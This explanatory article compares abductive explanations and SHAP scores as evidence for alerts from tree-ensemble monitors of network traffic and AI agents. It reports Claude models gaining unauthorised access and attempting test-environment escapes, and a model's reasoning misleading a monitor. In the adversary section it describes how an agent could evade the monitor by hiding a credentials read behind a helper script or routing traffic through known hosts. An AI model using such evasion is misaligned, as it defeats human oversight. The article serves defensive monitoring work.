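# Abductive Explanations and Shapley Attributions as Evidence for an AI Monitor's Alerts

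## How an AI monitor raises an alert and what an explanation of it must show

An AI monitor is a machine-learning model that takes measurements of a system's behaviour as input and outputs, for each case, either an *alert* or no alert. Organisations use such monitors to detect intruders in network traffic and unauthorised actions by AI agents. Someone still has to decide how far to trust each alert, often quickly and with other alerts waiting. Software can give that person an explanation along with the alert.

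Two kinds of explanation are available when the monitor is a *tree ensemble*, a model that combines many decision trees. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of inputs whose current values guarantee the verdict. A Shapley attribution gives each input a number, its share of the model's output. The two use different mathematics and can point to different inputs, so a person deciding whether to shut down a server or an agent needs to know which conclusions each one supports.

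### Monitors, alerts and features

A monitor observes a system only through *features*, which are single measurements such as a count, a duration or a yes/no flag. In network intrusion detection, a monitor usually evaluates a flow, a summary record of one exchange between two machines. Typical features of a flow are its duration in seconds, the bytes sent each way, the number of packets and whether certain control flags appeared. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) explains alerts on three mobile-network traffic datasets with 83, 92 and 478 features per record.

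The *feature space* is the set of all possible combinations of feature values. Much of it is empty in practice. In one of the 5G collections, for instance, one feature is the total number of bytes and two others are the bytes in each direction, so the feature space contains records whose total is smaller than its parts. The monitor gives a verdict on such records even though no network produces them.

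The newer setting is AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and reaching the network, usually with their user's privileges. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) records the requests that an agent and all its subprocesses make to the operating system, including the commands they run, the files they open and the hosts they contact. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reduces a web-browsing agent's log to 31 counts, rates and indicators, including repeated actions and execution errors. Either kind of record can become a row of features, much like a network flow.

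Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company changed after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. One change was a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a human. The post also reports that automated monitors had flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

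Explanations can help with that kind of mistake, but not with attacks that raise no alert. A monitor with a good overall score may still miss many attacks. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) tested tree ensembles on public collections of network traffic. On one collection, the weighted F1 score (a common summary of precision and detection, with 1 as the best value) was 0.73, although the monitor caught only 44% of attacks. On attack families held out of training, F1 exceeded 0.998 while the detection rate fell to zero.

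### How trees combine into a verdict

A decision tree is a branching series of simple tests. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold ("fewer than 40 packets?"), and the result determines which branch to follow. Each case follows exactly one path, which ends at a leaf that holds an output. Small trees are easy to read but tend to be inaccurate, and large ones tend to fit noise in their training data, so practitioners combine many trees.

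Tree ensembles commonly combine the outputs of their trees in one of two ways. In a *random forest* with majority voting, each leaf names a class, and the model predicts the class that gets the most votes from the trees. In *boosted trees*, each leaf holds a score, and the model adds up the scores for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. Training builds these small trees in sequence, each one correcting errors left by the trees before it. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that sorts iris flowers into three species with two trees per species. For one flower, the two trees for the species *setosa* contribute 0.42762 and 0.29522, a total of 0.72284. The totals for the other two species are −0.40355 and −0.41645, so the model predicts *setosa*. A monitor has only two classes, alert and no alert, so it needs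 only one total and raises an alert when that total passes a threshold.

Trees suit logs because a test such as "more than 10,000 bytes?" depends only on the order of the values. A few enormous transfers therefore do not distort it, and flags, counts and durations can be used together without rescaling. Trees no longer have a general advantage over neural networks on tabular data. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared untuned models on 1,815 datasets and found boosted trees best on 31.6% of them, neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, on 34.5%. Boosted trees kept an advantage where features were strongly skewed, and they trained much faster than the neural networks. The version of TabPFN in that comparison handles at most about 10,000 rows, whereas the largest of the three 5G collections has more than a million. For network flows in particular,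 Bouke and colleagues still describe boosted trees and random forests as dominant.

Monitors for agents use a wider mix of methods. Pan and colleagues use logistic regression, a weighted sum of the features, and Bühler and colleagues use fixed rules. Tree ensembles can also work for agents. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) extracted 16 features from the execution traces of two multi-agent systems, including token counts, delays and the number of steps. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, separated normal from anomalous runs with accuracies of 98% and 95%. The anomalies were loops, errors and departures from the expected path rather than attacks, so the result doesn't show how well trees would catch a hostile agent.

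An alert needs a separate explanation when the monitor combines many tests to reach its verdict. When one of the fixed rules in AgentSpy matches, the alert lists the rule, the system call and the process responsible, which fully explains why it fired. The XGBoost monitor that Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani trained has 100 trees, each up to ten tests deep, so one verdict can depend on up to a thousand comparisons. A printout of them would be accurate but too long to be useful.

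### A monitor with three features

A much smaller monitor shows the same structure and is easy to check by hand. It watches an AI agent through three yes/no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- A: the agent contacted an unknown host.
- B: the agent read a credentials file.
- C: the agent was active out of hours.

Each feature has its own tree, which tests only that feature and votes for an alert if it is 1 and against if it is 0. The monitor raises an alert when at least two trees vote for one, that is, when A + B + C ≥ 2. Four of the eight points in the feature space produce an alert: the three with exactly two features equal to 1 and the one with all three equal to 1.

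The case to explain happened in the middle of a working day, when an agent read a credentials file and contacted a host that was not on its list.

| Feature | Value | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A, unknown host | 1 | alert |
| B, credentials file | 1 | alert |
| C, out of hours | 0 | no alert |

Two of the three trees vote yes, so the monitor raises an alert. The same monitor is also a boosted ensemble if each tree adds +1 for yes and −1 for no and the alert threshold is zero, which gives a total of +1 in this case. A and B resemble real prohibitions, since Bühler and colleagues list reading a private key and contacting a host outside the task's allow list as things an agent must never do. Under their rules, either alone would be enough for an alert. This monitor requires two signs together, and that interaction between features makes even a monitor this small worth explaining.

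### Selecting features and scoring them

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani say, roughly, that a scoring method such as Shapley attribution estimates which features influence the output and by how much, while a logic-based method such as abductive explanation finds which features and values justify the output. For a monitor with 478 features, Shapley attribution gives 478 scores, many of which may be zero or close to it. An abductive explanation gives an unranked list of features and values, which may be short.

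People often sort the scores and read the top five or ten features as the reasons for an alert, but the scoring procedure doesn't ensure that those features would produce the alert without the rest. Likewise, a set of features that is sufficient for the alert doesn't show how much each feature moved the output.

Scores can also show which features matter most to a monitor overall, which is easy to confuse with explaining a single alert. Pathak and colleagues used SHAP, the standard software for Shapley attributions, to find which features mattered most to their monitors across whole datasets. The number of tools called and the number of steps taken ranked near the top, but a particular alert may have fired for other reasons.

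### Three claims that an explanation might support

People usually read an explanation of an alert to work out why the monitor fired, what happened in the world, or what to do next. An explanation is *reliable evidence* when it supports the claim someone uses it for, so the same explanation can be reliable for one of these conclusions and unreliable for another.

The question of why the monitor fired is about a mathematical function and one input to it. The model is on disk and the input is in the log, so in principle anyone can check the answer. In the three-feature case, the correct answer involves the trees for A and B and the two-vote threshold.

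The same alert can have different causes. The agent may have stolen a password and sent it away, or it may have needed the credentials to deploy software to a server that an administrator had added that morning and forgotten to put on the list. The monitor receives A=1, B=1, C=0 either way, so any explanation that depends only on the monitor and its input is the same in both cases. *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026), a study of how language-model agents investigate alerts, describes the same problem on a web service. A spike in failed logins looks like someone trying stolen passwords, but it can also come from an authorised vulnerability scan, a misread health check or an exposed administration panel. Distinguishing these causes requires further evidence, such as change tickets and configuration files, which the monitor did not receive.

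When attacks are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alerts. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, and one session in 10,000 is an attack. In a million sessions, it will raise 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about one alert in a hundred is real. Each false alert also has an explanation, which may accurately describe why the monitor raised it. Research datasets tend to hide this problem. About 96% of the training records for the 478-feature monitor were malicious. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also concentrated on alerts they knew to be correct, reasoning that these call for countermeasures, but a responder does not yet know which alerts are correct.

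*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats SHAP values as measures of a statistical relationship between features and predictions, not of causes, and warns that they cannot prove malevolent intent on their own. The same warning applies to abductive explanations. Even a rigorous proof that certain values force the model's verdict does not establish that a case involving a credentials file is a theft.

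What to do next depends on both of the other claims and on the harm that acting or not acting could do. Wiping a production server needs much more justification than pausing an agent for ten minutes. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Liu and Wang rate dismissing a real attack as the worst mistake in triage, because the incident closes without a response. An explanation can still help by showing where to look, for example at which credentials the agent read. But a step that would have prevented the alert may not limit the damage now, as when the unknown host is blocked after a password has already been sent to it.

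### What an adversary may control

All of this becomes harder when an adversary wants the verdict or its explanation to be wrong. The adversary could be an intruder, an insider, a supplier of the monitoring software or the monitored agent itself, and may control the inputs, the monitor or the explanation procedure.

An agent needs the least access to control the *inputs*, because it only has to behave differently. For example, an agent that works only in office hours keeps C at 0. Liu and Wang assume an attacker who writes part of the evidence, such as request contents and command lines, and wants a benign verdict. How much of the input an agent can control depends on where the measurements come from. If B comes from the agent's own log, a helper script can read the credentials file and the log will show only that the script ran. An operating-system-level recorder, like that of Bühler and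 colleagues, captures the read itself. Monitors that take in an agent's written reasoning can also be misled by it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one set of its monitors would have missed its most worrying incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat a real environment as a simulated one.

Someone controls the *monitor* if they can influence its training data, its thresholds or the model file. If they replace the tree for B with one that always votes no, reading credentials stops counting towards an alert. An exact explanation will describe the altered monitor accurately, so it will give B no role. A reviewer might notice this or might be reassured by it.

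Someone who controls only the *explanation procedure* can change what the reviewer reads about an alert, but not the monitor or the alert itself. They could tamper with the program that computes the explanation, its settings or the data it uses. SHAP, for example, can compare a case with a sample of background data, and a different sample can produce different scores for the same alert. An abductive explanation depends on a faithful translation of the trees into logic and on the software that reasons over it. An outsider would normally have to break into the monitoring system to tamper with any of these, but a supplier who delivers the monitor and its explanations as one product has access from the start.

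## The case for abductive explanations with a guarantee

Researchers in formal explainability apply logic and automated proof to machine-learning models. They argue that people who act on high-stakes verdicts need the guarantee an abductive explanation gives, and that the most popular explanation tools do not provide one.

### Sufficient sets and minimal ones

Two groups arrived at the idea independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) published it for Bayesian network classifiers under the name PI-explanations. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) proposed it for any model that can be written as logical constraints. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the definition in common use today.

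Let κ(x) be the monitor's verdict on a point x in the feature space, and let v be the case to explain. A set X of features is *sufficient* under this condition:

> For every point x in the feature space, if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The guarantee covers every combination of values for the features outside X, including combinations that are missing from the training data and some that no real system produces. Sampling cannot establish this, because a program could try a million records without seeing the verdict change and still miss one that changes it.

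The full set of features is always sufficient, because only the case itself matches all its values, but it explains nothing. An *abductive explanation* is therefore defined as a minimal sufficient set, meaning that removing any one feature would make it insufficient.

In the three-feature monitor, an alert requires at least two votes, and the midday alert had A=1 (unknown host), B=1 (credentials file) and C=0 (office hours). With A and B fixed at 1, the total is 2 or 3 depending on C, so {A, B} is sufficient. If A is free, it can be 0, and the total falls to 1 even with B and C fixed. The same happens if B is free. Every sufficient set therefore contains both A and B, so {A, B} is the only abductive explanation.

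Other alerts have several abductive explanations. If the agent had done the same things at night, all three features would be 1 and any two would be enough for the alert, so {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} would each be an abductive explanation. The explanations of one verdict can also differ in length. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) describes a forest of three trees that recognises a genus of orchids from four yes/no features. For a flower with all four, one abductive explanation has two features and another has three. Both are minimal, because neither would be enough with any of its features removed.

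The orchid forest also shows why copying out the tests that the trees applied isn't enough. It rejects a second flower, and the paths through the trees that voted against it involve three features, but one of those features forces the rejection by itself.

### Why no counterexample can exist

The letters PI stand for *prime implicant*, an older notion from logic. An implicant of a formula is a set of conditions that together make the formula true. It is prime if it needs all of them. The example monitor raises an alert when this formula is true:

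> (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

The three bracketed parts are its prime implicants. Only "A and B" is true of the midday alert, so that is the alert's PI-explanation. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) stress in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* that a prime implicant of the classifier explains a decision only if it is also true of the case at hand. They use a third name for such an explanation, *sufficient reason*. Marques-Silva treats PI-explanations and abductive explanations as equivalent by definition, so a theorem about one holds for the other.

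A counterexample to {A, B} would be a point where A and B are both 1 and the monitor raises no alert. A set that meets the definition has no counterexamples, and software has to prove this before it outputs the set. It encodes the trees as logical constraints, adds the fixed feature values and the requirement that the verdict be different, and runs a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the constraints. The solver either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists.

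An abductive explanation starts from one case and yields a rule that holds for every case. Darwiche and Hirth prove that two decisions with a sufficient reason in common must be the same. If {A, B} explains one alert, a security team knows that the monitor will alert on every later session in which an agent contacts an unknown host and reads a credentials file, until someone retrains the monitor.

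### What would have changed the verdict

A reviewer may also want to know what would have prevented the alert. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that can change the verdict when only they vary. It requires just one such point with a different verdict, whereas sufficiency requires the same verdict at every point that shares the fixed feature values. For the midday alert, {A} is a contrastive explanation because setting A to 0 leaves one vote, and {B} is another. Varying C alone does not change the verdict.

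This is useful in triage. If the unknown host turns out to be the new server that the administrator forgot to list, a reviewer can tell from {A} that correcting this one entry would have prevented the alert. A wrong timestamp could not have caused the alert, because C appears in neither explanation.

A *hitting set* for a family of sets contains at least one element from every set in the family. The abductive explanations of a verdict are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa, so each family of explanations determines the other. Marques-Silva states this duality, which builds on Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis. At midday, the only minimal set that hits both {A} and {B} is {A, B}, and the minimal sets that hit {A, B} are {A} and {B}.

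*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) gives a short proof, roughly as follows. If a set of fixed features contains no feature from some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free, so the verdict can change and the fixed set is not sufficient. If the fixed set contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, no contrastive explanation is completely free, so the verdict cannot change.

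With more features, the duality is useful for auditing a decision. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for admission to an academic programme. The classifier admits Luna, who passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, has applied before and comes from a rich hometown.

| Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
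|---|---|
| hometown | exam, grades, hometown |
| exam, grades | exam, work, hometown |
| exam, work | exam, earlier application, hometown |
| grades, work, earlier application | grades, work, hometown |

Changing the hometown alone would reverse the decision, so the hometown has to appear in every abductive explanation. Darwiche and Ji call the decision biased for this reason. An auditor could check a monitor for the same pattern, such as alerts that always depend on which team started the agent.

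A feature is *relevant* to a verdict if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that these are also the features that occur in at least one contrastive explanation, so an analyst can use either family to identify them. At midday, A and B are relevant and C is irrelevant. At night, all three are relevant. Relevance is therefore a property of a single verdict, not of the monitor as a whole. Critics of SHAP scores use relevance as their standard for which features should get a nonzero score.

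Darwiche and Hirth use the same ideas to give everyday sentences exact meanings. A decision happens "because" of some properties only if those properties are its only sufficient reason. For example, the midday alert fired because the agent contacted an unknown host and read a credentials file. The night alert has three sufficient reasons, so no sentence of that form is true of it. It is still true that the night alert would have fired even if the agent had worked in office hours, because the agent contacted an unknown host and read a credentials file.

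Contrastive explanations are also related to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered to change a model's output. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a contrastive explanation with k features corresponds to an adversarial example that changes k features. An agent could have avoided the midday alert with one change, such as sending its traffic through a known host, but would have needed two to avoid the night alert. The size of the smallest contrastive explanation is therefore the minimum number of features an evader must change, although it does not measure how hard each change is. No adversarial example exists while the features in an abductive explanation stay fixed.

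### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) compute an abductive explanation in one pass through the features. The program starts with every feature fixed at its present value. It then frees each feature in turn and uses the solver to check whether the verdict can change. It fixes the feature again if the verdict can change and leaves it free otherwise. The features still fixed at the end form the explanation.

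For the midday alert, the run looks like this:

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Can the verdict change? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B=1, C=0 | Yes: A=0 leaves one vote | Keep A |
| B | A=1, C=0 | Yes: B=0 leaves one vote | Keep B |
| C | A=1, B=1 | No: there are two or three votes | Drop C |

The program calls the solver once per feature. It never has to retest a feature it has kept, because freeing more features cannot rule out a change of verdict that was already possible. When the program tested A, the verdict could change even with B and C fixed, so A is still necessary after the program frees C.

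The order of testing can affect the result. For the night alert, testing in the order A, B, C drops A and ends with {B, C}. The reverse order ends with {A, B}. Both answers are correct, but a reader who sees only one may not realise that there are others. The program tends to keep the features it tests last, so an analyst can put features that are easy to verify, such as an entry in a host list, at the end of the order.

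The loop does not always find the shortest explanation, so the same paper uses another procedure for that, based on hitting sets. The program keeps a list of the sets of features the solver has changed to change the verdict. It picks a smallest set that includes at least one feature from each set on the list, then checks whether fixing those features forces the verdict. If it doesn't, the program adds the solver's counterexample to the list and tries again. The first set to pass is a shortest explanation, though the number of rounds can grow exponentially in the worst case.

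### An example with boosted trees

In boosted trees, the solver has to compare sums of scores instead of counting votes. For example, the iris model of Izza and colleagues classifies as *setosa* a flower with petal length 1.4, petal width 0.2, sepal length 5.1 and sepal width 3.5. Suppose the petal length stays fixed and the other three measurements can take any value.

| Species | Total for this flower | Highest total with petal length fixed at 1.4 |
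|---|---|---|
| *Setosa* | 0.72284 | 0.72284 |
| *Versicolor* | −0.40355 | 0.64125 |
| *Virginica* | −0.41645 | −0.41645 |

The two *setosa* trees test only whether the petal length is below 2.45, so their total cannot change. The *virginica* trees both start by testing whether it is below 4.75, and the answer leads straight to a leaf, so that total is also constant. Only the *versicolor* total can rise. With a sepal width below 2.95 and a petal width below 1.7, its trees reach their best leaves, worth 0.36131 and 0.27994. The sum, 0.64125, is still less than 0.72284, so petal length alone guarantees the verdict.

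It is also the only abductive explanation. If the petal length rises to 4 and the other measurements stay the same, the *setosa* total falls to −0.41527 and the *versicolor* total becomes −0.06659, so the prediction changes to *versicolor*. Petal length is a contrastive explanation by itself, so every abductive explanation must include it.

The guarantee covers only which class wins, not the margin. *Setosa* leads *versicolor* by 1.12639 for the actual flower, but that lead can shrink to 0.08159 if the petal length stays the same and the other features vary. Staff who rank alerts by score would need other information to see how far the remaining features could move a score.

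### Counterexamples to heuristic explanations

The solver can also check explanations from other tools, because it can test whether a proposed set of features is sufficient with one question. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) did this for two popular tools, LIME and Anchor, in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. LIME approximates the model near a case with a simple linear model and scores the features by their weights. Anchor looks for a short if-then rule that holds near the case. Both tools query the model from outside, without proving anything about it.

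One of their examples is a small boosted-tree model that sorts animals into seven classes. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor explains this with a rule that has four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. The toad in the same dataset meets all four, yet the model classifies it as an amphibian. The rule omits the tail, and the toad's lack of one raises its amphibian score to 0.0079, above its reptile score of −0.0445. When the researchers repaired the rule with the solver, they got six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The model classifies every possible input that meets all six as a reptile.

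They then trained XGBoost models with 50 trees per class on five public datasets and checked an explanation from each tool for every distinct record. LIME takes the number of features to return as an input, so the researchers set it to the size of an abductive explanation for the same record.

| Dataset | Records | Anchor rules with a counterexample | LIME feature sets with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
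| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| Lending (bad loans) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Recidivism (released prisoners) | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% |

These rates measure only whether an explanation has at least one counterexample anywhere in the feature space. A rule that holds for 99 out of 100 similar people therefore counts as a failure, and the one exception may have a combination of features that no real person could have. Unlike the toad, which was a real record in its dataset, the solver's counterexamples need not be real records.

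Explanation length accounts for some of the pattern. On the German credit data, which has 21 features, Anchor's rules used 2.2 features on average, while the minimal sufficient sets used 9.0. On the lending data, the minimal sets averaged only 1.4 features, and Anchor was nearly always right. Short rules seem to fail when the verdict depends on many features at once.

The experiment did not include SHAP, but the LIME result is still relevant to the practice of treating the few highest-scoring features as the reasons for an alert. Even when given the right number of features to choose, LIME picked an insufficient set for most records in four of the five datasets.

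### The argument from high stakes

*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) argues that explanations without guarantees lead to distrust when people use them in high-risk or safety-critical settings. The reason, according to Izza and colleagues, is that an explanation can justify trust in a model only if it reflects what the model really does.

The three-feature monitor shows how a heuristic explanation can cause harm. Suppose a heuristic tool explains the midday alert by B alone, the reading of a credentials file. The reviewer then believes that the monitor raises an alert whenever an agent reads credentials. A week later, another agent reads the same file during office hours and sends it through a known host. That gives only one vote, so the monitor raises no alert. This case is a counterexample to the explanation {B}, but the reviewer takes the absence of an alert as evidence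 that nobody touched the file.

The value of a guarantee depends on who chooses the inputs. A rule with rare exceptions may work well for ordinary loan applications. But an intruder can search for the exceptions and use them every time, so a low failure rate on past data offers little protection. A proof that the rule has no exceptions removes this opportunity, though the proof covers only the monitor's own behaviour.

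Marques-Silva argues that formal explanations are still needed for models simple enough to read, such as a single decision tree, which are often proposed as an alternative for high-stakes decisions. The path that a case follows through a decision tree can contain arbitrarily many features that are unnecessary for the verdict, and a person reading the path has no easy way to tell which ones.

The argument is weaker where a reader can tolerate some uncertainty or cannot absorb a long explanation. Marques-Silva acknowledges that abductive explanations can be too large for a human decision-maker to take in, and describes probabilistic versions that use fewer features but allow a small chance of a different verdict. A reviewer who uses one gives up part of the guarantee that motivated the approach. The case also rests on what an explanation logically implies, not on experiments showing that reviewers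 make better decisions with it.

### The dispute over the word "abductive"

Computer scientists who work on logic use "abduction" for the formal task of finding hypotheses that are consistent with a background theory and, together with it, imply an observation. In philosophy, the word usually means inferring the most plausible cause of an observation, so some readers might expect an abductive explanation of an alert to name a probable cause, such as theft.

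Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) argued in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* that the explainability literature had "misused" even the formal term. They pointed out that abduction in general can produce any kind of hypothesis, whereas abductive explanations only select from the exact feature values of one sample.

Marques-Silva calls the objection "disconcerting" and replies by setting out the abduction problem in full. The hypotheses are the statements that each feature has its present value, the background theory is the encoded model, and the observation is the verdict. Any selection of these hypotheses is consistent with the theory, because the case satisfies them all. A selection implies the observation exactly when its features are sufficient. Abductive explanations are therefore the minimal solutions of a standard abduction problem. *Neuron Activation-based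 Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group as the objectors, now describes the earlier methods as special cases of abduction. Little disagreement about the word remains.

Their complaint about exact values still applies, and it matters for monitors that measure durations and byte counts. A guarantee for flows of exactly 48,210 bytes may never apply to another flow. *Inflated* explanations partly solve this by replacing single values with sets or ranges. In the iris example, the guarantee holds for every petal length below 2.45, because all the tests that matter have the same result throughout that range. Labbaf and colleagues go further by deriving formulas that relate features to one another, such as age and cholesterol in a model of heart-attack risk. The formulas for that model averaged 51 equations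 and inequalities, compared with about eight for an abductive explanation.

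## The case for Shapley attributions

A Shapley attribution gives each of the three features in the midday alert a signed number, which shows how much that feature counted for or against the alert. The abductive explanation, {A, B}, doesn't show how much the unknown host or the credentials file mattered, and it leaves out C, working in office hours, which counted against the alert.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use Shapley attributions to explain a model's prediction for one Titanic passenger. The model gives her a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female raised the prediction, while travelling third class and being an adult lowered it. The attributions show the direction and size of each effect, and the effects add up to the full 35-point difference.

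### Dividing a total between players

The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together should divide it. A *characteristic function* gives the amount that each group of players could earn without the others. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule for dividing the total. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as "his expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

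Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, in random order. Each receives the amount by which the group's value rises when they enter, which may be negative. A player's *Shapley value* is the average of these amounts over all possible orders. For player i, out of a set N of n players, the formula is:

> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ val(S ∪ {i}) − val(S) ], summed over every set S of players that does not contain i

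The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of the group S enter before player i. The second is what i adds to S.

Other rules for dividing the total are possible. The main argument for this one is that it alone meets four conditions, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko state as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
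- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are combined by adding their values, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, derived the same rule from efficiency, symmetry and *strong monotonicity*, which replaced the other two conditions. Strong monotonicity means that if a player's contribution to every group rises or stays the same from one game to another, that player's share must not fall.

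### Features as players

Shapley attribution explains a model by treating its features as the players and its output as the total to divide among them. But it isn't obvious what value to assign to a group of features, because a model normally can't produce an output without all its inputs.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines the value of a set of features as the model's expected output when those features are fixed at their present values and the rest are unknown. The unknown features take values from a *background distribution*, usually a sample of ordinary records. When no features are fixed, the expected output is the model's average output over the background, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. Shapley values computed from this characteristic function are called *SHAP scores*, and they add up to the difference between the present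 output and the base value.

Lundberg and Lee's "local accuracy" corresponds to efficiency, and their "consistency" is Young's monotonicity condition. For a monitor, consistency means that if a developer changes the model so that reading credentials contributes more in every combination of features, the score for that feature cannot fall. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the characteristic function is fixed, SHAP scores are the only additive attributions that have both properties and give zero to missing inputs.

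Averaging over orders solves a problem that simpler methods have with redundant evidence. One such method measures a feature's importance by hiding it and seeing how much the output changes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show that this fails for the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so both seem irrelevant. The Shapley calculation also includes what each value adds when the other is unknown. The expected result is 3/4 when both are unknown, and each value gets a score of 1/8, so the two scores together make up the remaining 1/4.

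The night alert has the same structure. Any two of its three features are enough to trigger it, so hiding any one of them doesn't change the output. If each feature is on half the time in the background, the average output is 1/2 and each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/6.

### The midday alert in numbers

For the midday alert, A=1, B=1 and C=0. Let the output be 1 for an alert and 0 for no alert, and suppose each feature is on half the time in the background, independently of the others. Štrumbelj and Kononenko likewise give every feature value equal weight, to avoid assuming which values matter.

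The calculation uses the expected output for each of the eight sets of features. For example, with only A fixed at 1, the monitor raises an alert if B or C is also on, which has probability 3/4. The last column repeats the calculation for a background where each feature is on 10% of the time.

| Features fixed | Expected output, each on 50% of the time | Expected output, each on 10% of the time |
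|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.028 |
| A=1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| B=1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| C=0 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| A=1, B=1 | 1 | 1 |
| A=1, C=0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B=1, C=0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Three features can be added in six orders. Against the 50% background, they change the expected output by these amounts:

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| A, C, B | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
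| B, A, C | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| B, C, A | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| C, A, B | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| C, B, A | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| **Average** | **+1/3** | **+1/3** | **−1/6** |

The scores add up to 1/2, the gap between the alert (1) and the average output (1/2). A and B get equal scores because they play the same part in the monitor. C gets a negative score because knowing that the agent worked in office hours makes an alert less likely while A or B is unknown. Once both are known, C makes no difference, so it does not appear in the abductive explanation. Critics regard a nonzero score for such an irrelevant feature as an error, while supporters regard it as information about how the evidence was balanced.

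Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, tested whether people divide credit as Shapley values do. They showed 33 people in the United States four small decision trees that gave a "sickness score" based on fever and cough, and asked them to divide the blame for the score among fever, cough and headache. In one tree, fever and cough each added 2 points, and having both added another 6. Against a background with no symptoms, Shapley values split the resulting 10 points equally between fever and cough. Methods based on Shapley values agreed with the participants' consensus in all 12 cases. However, the trees were simple enough for people to work out the answer themselves, and nobody had to act on the explanation.

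### The same alert against another background

An agent that reads credentials in half of its sessions would be unusual. If each feature is on only 10% of the time, the average output falls to 0.028, and averaging over the six orders gives 0.504 each for A and B and −0.036 for C. These add up to 0.972, the new gap between the alert's output and the average.

| Feature | Score, each on 50% of the time | Score, each on 10% of the time |
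|---|---|---|
| A, unknown host | 0.333 | 0.504 |
| B, credentials file | 0.333 | 0.504 |
| C, office hours | −0.167 | −0.036 |

A's score is twice C's against one background and 14 times C's against the other, although the monitor, the alert and the abductive explanation are the same in both cases. This would alarm a reader who took the scores as fixed properties of the monitor's decision.

Supporters reply that a SHAP score explains why an output is higher than usual, so it should depend on what is usual. Lundberg and Lee define the scores as explaining how to get from the base value to the current output, and the base value depends on the background. A session in office hours should explain little if agents rarely work outside those hours, but more if they work at night half the time. Similarly, the unknown host and the credentials file are more remarkable where both are rare.

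Shapley attributions also let an analyst choose the comparison. If the background is ordinary sessions, the SHAP scores explain why this session raised an alert when most do not. If the background is last month's alerts and the output is the monitor's numerical total, they explain why this alert's total was higher or lower than the others. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who publishes scores should report the reference they used. Without a record of the background, a reader of the SHAP scores can't tell what the alert was compared with.

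### Independent and conditional draws

The features in the example were independent of one another, but real features rarely are. When features are dependent, there are two ways to fill in the unknown ones.

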